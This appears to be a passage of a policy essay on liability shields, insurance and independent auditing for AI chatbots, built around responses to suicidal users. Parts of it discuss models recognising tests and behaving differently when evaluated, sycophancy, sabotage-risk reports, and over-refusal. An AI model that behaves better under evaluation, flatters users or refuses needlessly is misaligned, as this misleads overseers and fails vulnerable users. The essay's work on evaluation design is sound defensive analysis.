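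In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball compares the American liability system to a casino because a few injured people win large awards and most get nothing. He blames the spread of strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm even if it was careful, for driving out vaccine makers, making insurance nearly unaffordable for day-care centers, and causing public pools to remove their diving boards.

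The vaccine example is strong because Congress had to step in. Ball's opening example is weaker. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million, later cut to about $21 million, to a groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup. Ball says the Environmental Protection Agency and the World Health Organization both consider it an unlikely carcinogen. But the WHO's own cancer agency classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the jury was choosing between conflicting expert views.

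Ball doubts that a government agency could do better, because agencies adopt technology slowly and Congress often underfunds them. In his plan, a commission licenses several competing verifiers, each of which audits its clients every year. Nobody can sue a certified developer over harm from users' misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revokes a lax verifier's license, all of that verifier's clients lose their protection, so careful companies have a reason to avoid lax verifiers. Joining is voluntary, and Ball sees companies' choices as a market test of his system against ordinary liability. But those choices would show which system companies prefer, and they may prefer one because it is cheaper.

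The nonprofit Fathom now asks for less. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, makes the case with Hadfield in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Elected governments would decide what outcomes they want on matters such as child safety and self-harm, since these are choices about values. Private verifiers would design and run the tests. A certified company would have a stronger position in court, for example through a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but people could still sue it. Fathom (2026) celebrated the passage of California's SB 813 even though the bill no longer offered a shield.

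In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the general approach but argues that companies will accept the bargain only if they fear ordinary liability. If liability is as irrational as Ball says, legislators should fix it, but fixing it would remove companies' reason to accept.

Ball himself has partly moved away from the idea of a shield. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that the case looked like "the tort system working as designed". A central issue was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Ball pointed out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main Colorado and California measures mentioned it. He now wants a statute that would guide judges but "would not be a liability shield". His draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*,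 keeps the existing burdens of proof, though for three years it would also stop states from placing new mental-health duties on AI developers.

### The case for keeping liability

Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that nobody yet knows which precautions work. In comments on a California panel's draft report (Weil and Arnold 2025), they warn that a shield would greatly weaken companies' incentive to do anything its conditions don't require. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know their products best. Liability also costs companies more when they do more harm, and lets courts decide once the facts are known. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) says that a shield gives a company an incentive to do only what earns the shield, rather than to reduce risk by any worthwhile means. The paperwork shield in the worked example has this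 problem, but so do shields with useful conditions.

For example, if a legislature had listed the required precautions in early 2025, it would probably have left out precautions against sycophancy, as the laws of the time did. A company could then have followed the whole list and been immune from liability for the danger at issue in *Raine*.

Supporters can reply that verifiers would update their standards much faster than a legislature, so the objection is strongest against fixed lists. Researchers could test whether verifiers are fast enough by recording when each new danger first appears in a lawsuit, in a verifier's standard and in the companies' own tests. If lawsuits usually come first, a shield would cut off the earliest source of warnings.

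Weil and Arnold concede that there may be a case for limiting liability where injuries are common even when everybody takes proper care, as in medicine. Mental health conversations fit that description, since some of the people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans will die by suicide however it responds.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the general law of negligence and fraud for a different reason, distrust of legislatures. Large companies tend to shape statutes about new technology and then benefit from them. On that view, a shield written for AI developers deserves particular suspicion.

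In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the liability rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. These models can do almost anything, so they need a general and flexible rule. Negligence also accounts better than strict liability for benefits to people other than the developer. But Ramakrishnan thinks that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse", because a developer that investigates a danger produces evidence for the people suing it, as a chatbot company does when it builds a crisis detector. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation that empowers officials or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate. Fathom's verifiers could fill that role, but a developer that didn't want to learn about dangers could decline to join a voluntary scheme.

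Even people who want to keep liability disagree about how much it can do. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects an earlier argument by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives.

### How much credit careful companies already get

In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible. He reasoned that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but that a whole industry can lag behind. Some precautions, he wrote, are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

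Courts generally treat compliance with safety rules in the same way, as evidence of care but not conclusive evidence. The main exception is medical malpractice, where courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice set the standard. Opponents of shields think this already gives a careful company enough credit. It can show the jury its certificate and crisis protocol, and it will often win, as OpenAI did in Georgia. A shield changes the verdict only when the company met the standard and the jury would still have found it careless. Some of those cases will be like *The T.J. Hooper*, where the whole industry's standard was too low.

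A critic commenting on one of Ball's Hyperdimensional essays made a similar point, asking why companies with a financial interest should have the final say on what counts as careful. The critic was more open to private standards that the government oversees.

Supporters can answer that a company that met a good standard may still spend years in court before it wins, or may lose because jurors who have just heard how a teenager died think any missing precaution was obvious. How much this matters depends on how often such companies lose. There are no verdicts in chatbot suicide cases yet. When there are, independent reviewers could judge, without knowing the verdict, whether the standard each company had met was adequate.

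### Can courts judge a chatbot's design?

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, shares Ball's doubts about judges. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he adds that unclear rules are hardest on small companies, which can't afford large legal departments. But he also doubts that state officials have the expertise to enforce AI laws and expects a shortage of qualified auditors, and both would be problems for a shield too.

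Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that negligence cases usually decide narrow questions. After a car accident, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques. A jury can manage that question, but it doesn't cover larger decisions, such as whether to offer teenagers an emotionally intimate companion at all. That is one reason Weil prefers strict liability, under which the court doesn't have to decide whether the company was careful.

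Ramakrishnan would deal with the problem within negligence law, through what he calls a malfunction doctrine. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of what people are entitled to expect of a safe product, the case could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a suicide note, and jurors could judge that without understanding how OpenAI trained the model.

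Jurors can also compare products. Hand knew what a radio would have done because other tugs had one. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 behaved harmfully far less often than Replika, which suggests that a safer design was available. Jurors will find it harder to weigh the drawbacks of a safer design for other users, such as people who get a hotline number when they wanted to talk, because those users won't be in the courtroom.

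Medicine offers some evidence on whether courts award compensation at random. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors review 1,452 closed claims. About 73% of the claims over injuries caused by error had led to payment, compared with 28% of those without an error. Many claims were therefore wrongly paid or wrongly denied, but the outcomes were far from random.

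Researchers could test the argument from expertise directly for chatbots by giving mock juries and panels of clinicians and engineers the same chat logs and design records. The experts wouldn't agree completely, as OpenAI's clinicians sometimes disagreed about ChatGPT's answers. If juries differed from the experts only slightly more than the experts differed among themselves, the argument would be much weaker.

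### Does insurance work without liability?

Both sides hope that insurers will push companies toward safety. Weil and Arnold point out that companies buy liability insurance because they might have to pay claims. If a shield blocks those claims, the insurer never pays them, so the premium no longer reflects the danger, even if the law requires insurance. Hadfield and Freedman agree that insurers can't price AI risks without clear liability rules. They think a weaker shield, such as a presumption, leaves enough liability for insurers to offer certified companies a discount.

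The sharper disagreement is over who should do the checking. Weil compares verifiers that AI companies choose and pay to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because those agencies had a reason to please the banks that hired them. By contrast, an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims. Weil notes that fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, when it began in 1894, because they lost money when buildings burned. He would require AI developers to carry insurance and give them no immunity in return.

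Weil admits that premiums would not reflect the risk of catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover. The injuries in the chatbot suits don't pose that problem because they happen one at a time, and large insurers can cover even the rough estimate of $99 million for all 33 California cases.

Weil's plan has other weaknesses when applied to chatbots. An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, so the premium will be too low if most victims never sue. Insurance also protects a company from the cost of its own mistakes unless the company still pays part of each loss, as he recommends. And an insurer gains nothing when a chatbot helps a lonely person, so it may push for even more over-refusal than the company would choose.

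*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to combine Ball's shield with mandatory insurance. Ball had suggested that the shield could stop applying above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. The post proposes lowering that limit to two or three times the median "nuclear" verdict (one over $10 million), or roughly $48 million to $71 million. But a single death would usually fall below even the lower limit. If the shield covered the claim, the family would get nothing from the developer, and the insurer would have little reason to care about preventing such deaths.

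According to Weil, the insurer Munich Re has covered AI model performance since 2018, and Lloyd's underwriters now back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Researchers could check whether companies with better safety results pay lower premiums, and whether companies improve their products to get them. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that could provide a comparison. The state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help companies in court without fully shielding them. If certified companies there pay less for insurance but injure just as many people, the certificate is only making them harder to sue.

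### Users and outsiders

Weil worries most about people who never chose to use the product. A user who dislikes a chatbot's risks can switch to another one, but someone harmed by another person with a chatbot's help has no such choice. Weil and Arnold would let developers and users divide liability by contract, as long as outsiders kept their claims. Ball, replying to his critics, wrote on Hyperdimensional that safety advocates focus on outsiders at the expense of nearly everything else. He thinks contracts can also handle some harms to outsiders.

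This argument for liability is weakest for users and their families, who have brought most of the chatbot suits. But the assumption that users can protect themselves fits these users badly. Mathias Habib was 15, and American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. A person in crisis doesn't compare safety records, and someone attached to a companion character may find it painful to leave. Weil acknowledges that market pressure works poorly when harm is hard to detect or switching is difficult, and both are true of companion apps.

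Ball's shield would hurt third parties most. It covers harm from users' misuse, so the woman suing over the Florida State shooting would probably lose unless she could prove gross negligence or worse. Ball defends this by comparing AI to the telephone network, since victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison works better for a general tool than for a chatbot that allegedly encouraged the gunman, because a phone company doesn't write what is said on a call.

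The Habibs might keep their claim under this shield, but OpenAI could argue that a suicide is misuse. It made a similar argument about Adam Raine, saying he broke its terms by using ChatGPT for self-harm. Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* describes another version of the plan, in which the shield covers every tort claim in the state, with the same exceptions for serious misconduct. Under that version, the Habibs, too, would have to prove at least gross negligence.

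Whether users need less protection than outsiders depends partly on whether they act on safety information. Researchers could test this by publishing safety scores for companion apps and seeing whether users, or their parents, switch to the safer ones. If hardly anyone switches, the law has little reason to treat users as having accepted the risk. For outsiders, the most useful evidence would be how many serious injuries they suffer, and in how many of those cases the developer had warning signs it could have acted on.

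### What injured people would receive

| Approach | What the injured person can recover |
|---|---|
| Negligence, as now | Damages, if they prove carelessness and causation |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's changes | The same, but some extreme behavior by a model is enough to reach a jury |
| Presumption for certified companies (Fathom) | Damages, if they also overcome the presumption |
| Ball's 2025 shield | Nothing from a certified developer for harm from users' misuse, short of gross negligence |
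| Strict liability for harm to outsiders, with compulsory insurance (Weil) | Damages without proof of the developer's carelessness, and an insurer to help pay them |

Ball's best point about compensation is that lawsuits waste money. He cites estimates that about half of what courts award reaches the victims, compared with 85% in the federal program for vaccine injuries. But his plan doesn't include such a program. If a user harmed someone with a certified model, the victim would have to collect from the user, who may have no money.

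Congress created the vaccine program in 1986 and funds it with a small tax on each dose. Families don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the program also presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program pays $250,000 for a death. In return, families can't sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

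A similar fund for chatbots would compensate victims, but it would not answer the objection that a shield removes companies' reason to prevent injuries. Under a flat tax, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. The FDA reviews vaccines before they can be sold, but no agency does that for general chatbots, so each company's contributions would have to rise with the claims against it. Families would also lose the chance to learn through discovery what the company knew.

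Suicide would be hard to fit into such a program, because no symptom or time limit separates the deaths a chatbot contributed to from the rest. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a tenth of them had discussed it with a chatbot, and the fund paid each of their families $250,000, it would cost about $1.2 billion a year and pay for many deaths that no chatbot caused. If families had to prove causation instead, they would still face the hardest part of the lawsuits the fund replaced.

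*Liability for Misuse of Models* suggests a smaller fund to compensate victims when the person who misused the model can't pay them in full. The verifiers would supply the money, which would also give them a reason to be strict. Whether the fund would be enough depends on how much capital they had to put up, and the post doesn't give a figure.

Existing no-fault programs could show how many injured people a fund pays, how long they wait and how much of the money reaches them. Workers' compensation is the better place to look for an effect on safety, because many employers' premiums depend on their own past claims. If employers prevent more injuries when premiums work this way, a chatbot fund with similar pricing could replace some of the safety incentive that a shield removes.

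## Which conditions would make chatbots safer?

A legislature that wants chatbots to respond well to suicidal users could offer a liability shield to companies whose chatbots do, but it would need a condition that a court can check. It could require a filed policy, a hotline message whenever certain words appear, or good results on test conversations the company hasn't seen.

### One aim, three conditions

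A company can most easily meet the first condition by copying another company's policy. Some state companion-chatbot laws require companies to post their crisis protocols online, as Tobey and colleagues note, so a lawyer could adapt one in an afternoon without changing anything for users. In court, the company produces a stamped copy of the policy, and the case may end before anyone reads a conversation. If the company also has to follow its policy, the court must compare the policy with the chat logs, but the company can prepare for that by writing a policy that promises very little.

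A programmer could meet the second condition by adding a filter that displays the 988 crisis line whenever a user types a listed phrase. The filter would show the message to a student who asks about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* but miss a boy who writes that his family would be better off without him. It wouldn't affect what the chatbot writes next, so a user could see the number and then read a reply encouraging suicide. A court could check compliance almost perfectly by searching the logs for the phrases. The condition would still help some users of the companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested, which rarely mentioned a crisis line. It would add little to the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues studied, which already recommended outside help nearly every time.

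The third condition takes more work to write. Suppose an outside tester prepares 2,000 conversations and keeps them secret. In half of them the simulated user is in danger. In the other half the user is sad, curious or writing fiction, but safe. Half of each group are long, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. Clinicians then mark two kinds of failure. One is a missed crisis, in which the chatbot overlooks the danger, makes it worse or abandons the user after reciting a number. The other is a needless refusal. To qualify, the company must keep each kind of failure to 5% or less, in short and long conversations alike. (These numbers are invented.)

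The limits on missed crises and needless refusals need to be separate. If 0.15% of conversations involved a crisis, a chatbot that ignored every crisis would still handle 99.85% of conversations correctly. A chatbot that answered every mention of sadness or death with crisis support might miss no crises, but it would fail on needless refusals, because the student would never get an answer about *Romeo and Juliet*. An outside appeal like the one in the Tilburg experiment couldn't replace the limit on needless refusals, because chatbot users often can't tell that they have been refused.

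A company couldn't pass this test with a document or a word filter, and the cheapest honest way to qualify would be to improve the chatbot. A court would check that the certificate covers the version the user talked to and that the company hid nothing from the tester. The clinicians, rather than judges and juries, would have to decide what a good answer looks like, but OpenAI's clinicians didn't always agree with one another. A public body should therefore write and publish the scoring guide, even though the conversations stay secret.

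### Outcome tests or lists of measures

The closest evidence for judging companies by outcomes comes from employment law. Federal contractors that were accountable for specific hiring and promotion goals ended up with more women and minorities in management, while diversity training did little. Counting managers is much easier than judging conversations, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a company rewarded for its chatbot's results on a suicide test might neglect eating disorders or emotional dependence. So a test of one danger should protect the company only against claims about that danger.

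Lists work better for precautions that a test can't observe, such as keeping records or having trained staff available at night. A list also lets a small company know which precautions are enough. California's new law on companion chatbots for children relies heavily on lists. Its requirements include documented risk assessments, age checks and a published child safety policy, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

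Colorado is trying to combine the two. The governor signed its Chatbot Safety Act on May 29, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The act requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence in minors. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents objected that such wording was weak.

In August the state proposed factors for judging those measures, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Officials would consider whether a company:

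- regularly tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors
- checked that they still worked after model updates
- monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports
- promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

A similar list covers sexual content. For that content, officials would also consider whether other companies already use comparable safeguards and whether the company could have chosen not to release the chatbot.

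These factors would guide the state's enforcement but wouldn't shield a company from a family's lawsuit. They don't cover suicide, for which the draft requires an annual report. In that report, companies would have to describe their crisis protocols, including how they distinguish real danger from figures of speech. They would also give the number of conversations, the number of referrals, and the share of referrals that went to users who showed signs of risk under a clinically validated method. The state could demand the supporting records within 30 days.

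This would be much more informative than California's count of referrals. In the earlier example of three crisis detectors, the share of justified referrals is 6.3% for the standard detector and 3.5% for the weak one, so the weak one no longer looks as good. But a company could get the best figure by referring only users who state a plan outright. If it caught 500 of the 1,500 crises and raised 100 false alarms, it would report that 83% of its referrals were justified, even though it missed 1,000 people. The draft requires companies to explain how they measure missed crises, but it lets each one choose its own method. The results would be comparable if every company had to use the same test, with cases it had not seen beforehand.

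The rules were not final when the state held its hearing on October 26. An interim draft of October 6 had already replaced the August text, so some details may have changed. The August draft had an error that needed fixing, because it required a report covering all of 2027 by July 1 of that year. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that final rules would come only shortly before they take effect on January 1, 2027. He complains that the state hasn't estimated the cost to businesses. He is also not much reassured by the state's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, because it doesn't bind future enforcement. Tobey and colleagues think the final rules could influence regulators and courts elsewhere, because the other states with such laws have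 no comparable guidance.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company that wants the certificate should not choose who grants it. TRUSTe's history suggests this, and an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For some of the factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings.

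Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. Under the new one, auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Random assignment would achieve less for chatbots if only two or three organizations were competent to test them.

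In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose further protections for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. A nonprofit modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

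An auditor with its own funding is harder to pressure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That helps its independence, as long as the money doesn't come from companies it evaluates.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders do

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access to its offices and internal systems as its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR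 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's terms are tighter. On November 16 it announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

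OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the company's new safety program falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but still welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

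For the same reason, nobody can force OpenAI to continue it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR also has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, has too few staff, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit. They are also hard to avoid in a small field, which is a reason to disclose them and to have a second organization recheck some of the work.

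Redactions are a harder problem, because some of the redacted information could help criminals or competitors. A partial solution is to have someone who has read the full text assess the redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using four criteria.

Access to the full text can change what a reader concludes. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions, and still can't check most of the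 evidence.

Apollo Research also negotiated permission to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to let Apollo see something important, Apollo can at least tell readers.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible if a report would teach people how to get around a safeguard, but less sensible if parents need a warning, because teenagers would keep using a chatbot that the company knew was failing. A shield could set a maximum delay, require the unredacted report to go to a regulator at once, and let the regulator order earlier publication.

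These pilots show that large AI companies can admit outsiders without being promised immunity. But the pilots mostly concern deception, sabotage and loss of control, so they don't show how well outsiders can assess responses to suicidal users.

### A safe harbor for auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose a safe harbor, but theirs protects safety researchers and auditors, not AI companies. Someone who poses as a suicidal 15-year-old to test a chatbot may be breaking the company's terms of use, and the company could close the account or threaten to sue. The proposal would protect people who do such work in good faith if they follow established best practices. For a chatbot test, those might include keeping users' data secure and promptly telling the company about a dangerous fault.

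The protection is also supposed to avoid "a liability gap". Otherwise, an auditor who carelessly passed a dangerous chatbot might use the safe harbor as a defense if sued by a family whose child the chatbot had harmed.

This bargain is easier to defend than a shield for developers because it makes testing safer without reducing what the company owes anyone it injures. Dean Ball, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who disagree about shields for developers, all contributed to the paper, although contributors didn't have to endorse every recommendation.

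### Logs, known faults and new versions

An auditor needs chat logs as well as test results, because a company can follow its protocol in tests and neglect it at night or in another language. But logs are an inefficient way to find missed crises. In the earlier example, the standard detector missed 150 crises among the roughly 979,000 conversations it didn't flag, so an auditor reading those at random would need to read about 6,500 to find one. Logs are more useful for checking whether the test conversations resemble real ones, and for investigating complaints. The conversations are very private, so auditors should read them on the company's premises, with names removed.

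Once a company learns of a serious fault, it should have a deadline for fixing it. The RISE Act sets a 30-day deadline, but only for updating documents. The EPA's Audit Policy requires companies to correct the violation itself, and plants that reported their own violations improved afterwards. The repair would seldom hurt a company in court, because federal rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence. A record showing that the company knew of the fault could still hurt it, but with an unseen test, the company can't avoid such a record by not looking for faults.

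A company that hides a fault from the tester should lose its protection, and injured people should be able to prove the concealment themselves, unlike patients after *Buckman*. Proving it would require at least some discovery, so the shield couldn't end every case at the start.

Penalties also reduce the share of cheating companies an auditor must catch to make cheating unprofitable. In the worked example with 40% recovery, that share was three in four. If a company caught cheating also paid a penalty equal to what it owed its victims, the share would fall to three in eight.

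Certificates should also expire. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 performed very differently in Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, so a result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Even a small update can change a model's behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

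If every change to a chatbot voided its certificate, companies might delay improvements to keep their protection. A new model or memory feature could require the full test, while smaller updates could require a short automated one. A company making an urgent safety repair should be able to release it first and test it afterwards.

### How much liability should remain

A company that passes the test for a liability shield will still hurt some people, and lawsuits give it a reason to keep improving. Full immunity removes that reason. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care preserves part of it but is worth less to companies than full immunity.

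In the worked example, a verified shield with full immunity changed the company's conduct when victims recovered between 35% and 50% of their losses. If passing the same checks earned only a presumption that halved what victims recovered, that range would shrink to between about 44% and 50%. But the weaker shield would also cost victims less. At 60% recovery, where the company already has the safeguards, they would lose $2.4 million in compensation instead of $4.8 million.

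So a legislature can't rely on a modest shield to get careless companies to volunteer for testing. If it wants them tested, it should require the test, as Illinois requires audits of its largest AI developers. Companies that pass can then receive the presumption.

### Gaming, recognition and cost

Companies will train their chatbots to pass the test. That is harmless if the training also helps real users, but not if the chatbot has only memorized the expected answers. Using new conversations in every round makes memorizing harder. The rules also have to limit retakes. If the test allows a chatbot to miss at most 5% of crises, one that misses 6% on average has about a one-in-five chance of passing a test of 500 crisis conversations. If its maker could try three times and keep the best result, the chance would be almost half. The tester should publish the result of every attempt and allow a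 retake only after the company has changed the chatbot.

A model that recognizes the test is harder to deal with. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests, and researchers began to uncover the deception when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. A chatbot could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

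Testers can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary consumer accounts and basing their conversations on real ones, with the users' consent. They can also compare test results with a sample of logs. If the chatbot handles 97% of simulated crises well but only 80% of the real ones in the logs, the certificate should be withdrawn. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of auditing that could rule out serious deception by a company, but they say it isn't yet feasible, which is another reason for courts not to treat a certificate as conclusive.

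Cost is a fair objection. Suppose clinicians charge $100 an hour and take an average of 20 minutes to score a conversation. If two clinicians score each conversation and a third settles the quarter on which they disagree, scoring 2,000 conversations would cost about $150,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up with $5 million would spend 3% of its money on one test, and more whenever it changed its model. If an automated judge scored everything and clinicians checked only a tenth, the clinicians would cost about $15,000. The judge would also have to be validated, and validation was a weakness of Liao and colleagues' study.

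Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a small companion app can be more dangerous than a large general assistant. It would be better for larger companies to pay most of the cost through the common fund. A start-up that builds on another company's model could also reuse some of that company's test results, but the finished app would still need testing because the start-up's instructions and characters can undo the model's safeguards.

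### A proposed design

Together, these choices suggest a law requiring every chatbot company with more than a set number of users to take the unseen test. Smaller companies could take it at little or no cost. A public body would assign the tester and publish the results. A company that passes would get a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care in responding to suicidal users. It would lose the presumption if it concealed a material fact, left a serious known fault unrepaired after 30 days, or released a major new version without testing it. Checks could become less frequent as a company builds a record, as in Utah's prescribing pilot, but that record should be based on the number of crises the chatbot has handled, not all its conversations.

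This is a proposal, and much of the evidence for it comes from other industries or from economic models.

| Part of the design | Closest support | What still lacks direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen test with two limits | Simulated users revealed large differences between chatbots | That better scores mean fewer injuries and deaths |
| Assigned tester, paid from a common fund | The Gujarat experiment | That this works for judging conversations |
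| Publication without a veto | METR's reviews of Anthropic | That a company would keep cooperating after a very damaging report |
| Deadline for repairs | The EPA's Audit Policy | That 30 days is the right period |
| Loss of protection for concealment | The emails in the Cox case, and the worked example | How often anyone would detect concealment |
| Expiry after major changes | Different results for successive models | Where to draw the line between major and minor changes |
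| Presumption instead of immunity | Economic models | That the reward is large enough to affect companies' decisions |

In the Habib case, OpenAI would first have to show that the version of ChatGPT Mathias used in March 2026 had passed the test. The presumption would then help OpenAI defend against the claim that ChatGPT responded badly when he wrote that he was thinking of suicide, though his family could still overcome it with the chat logs. The claim that ChatGPT romanticized the deaths of philosophers would go ahead under ordinary law, unless the test had included conversations of that kind. If OpenAI had known for more than 30 days that this version failed in long conversations and hadn't fixed it, the presumption wouldn't apply.
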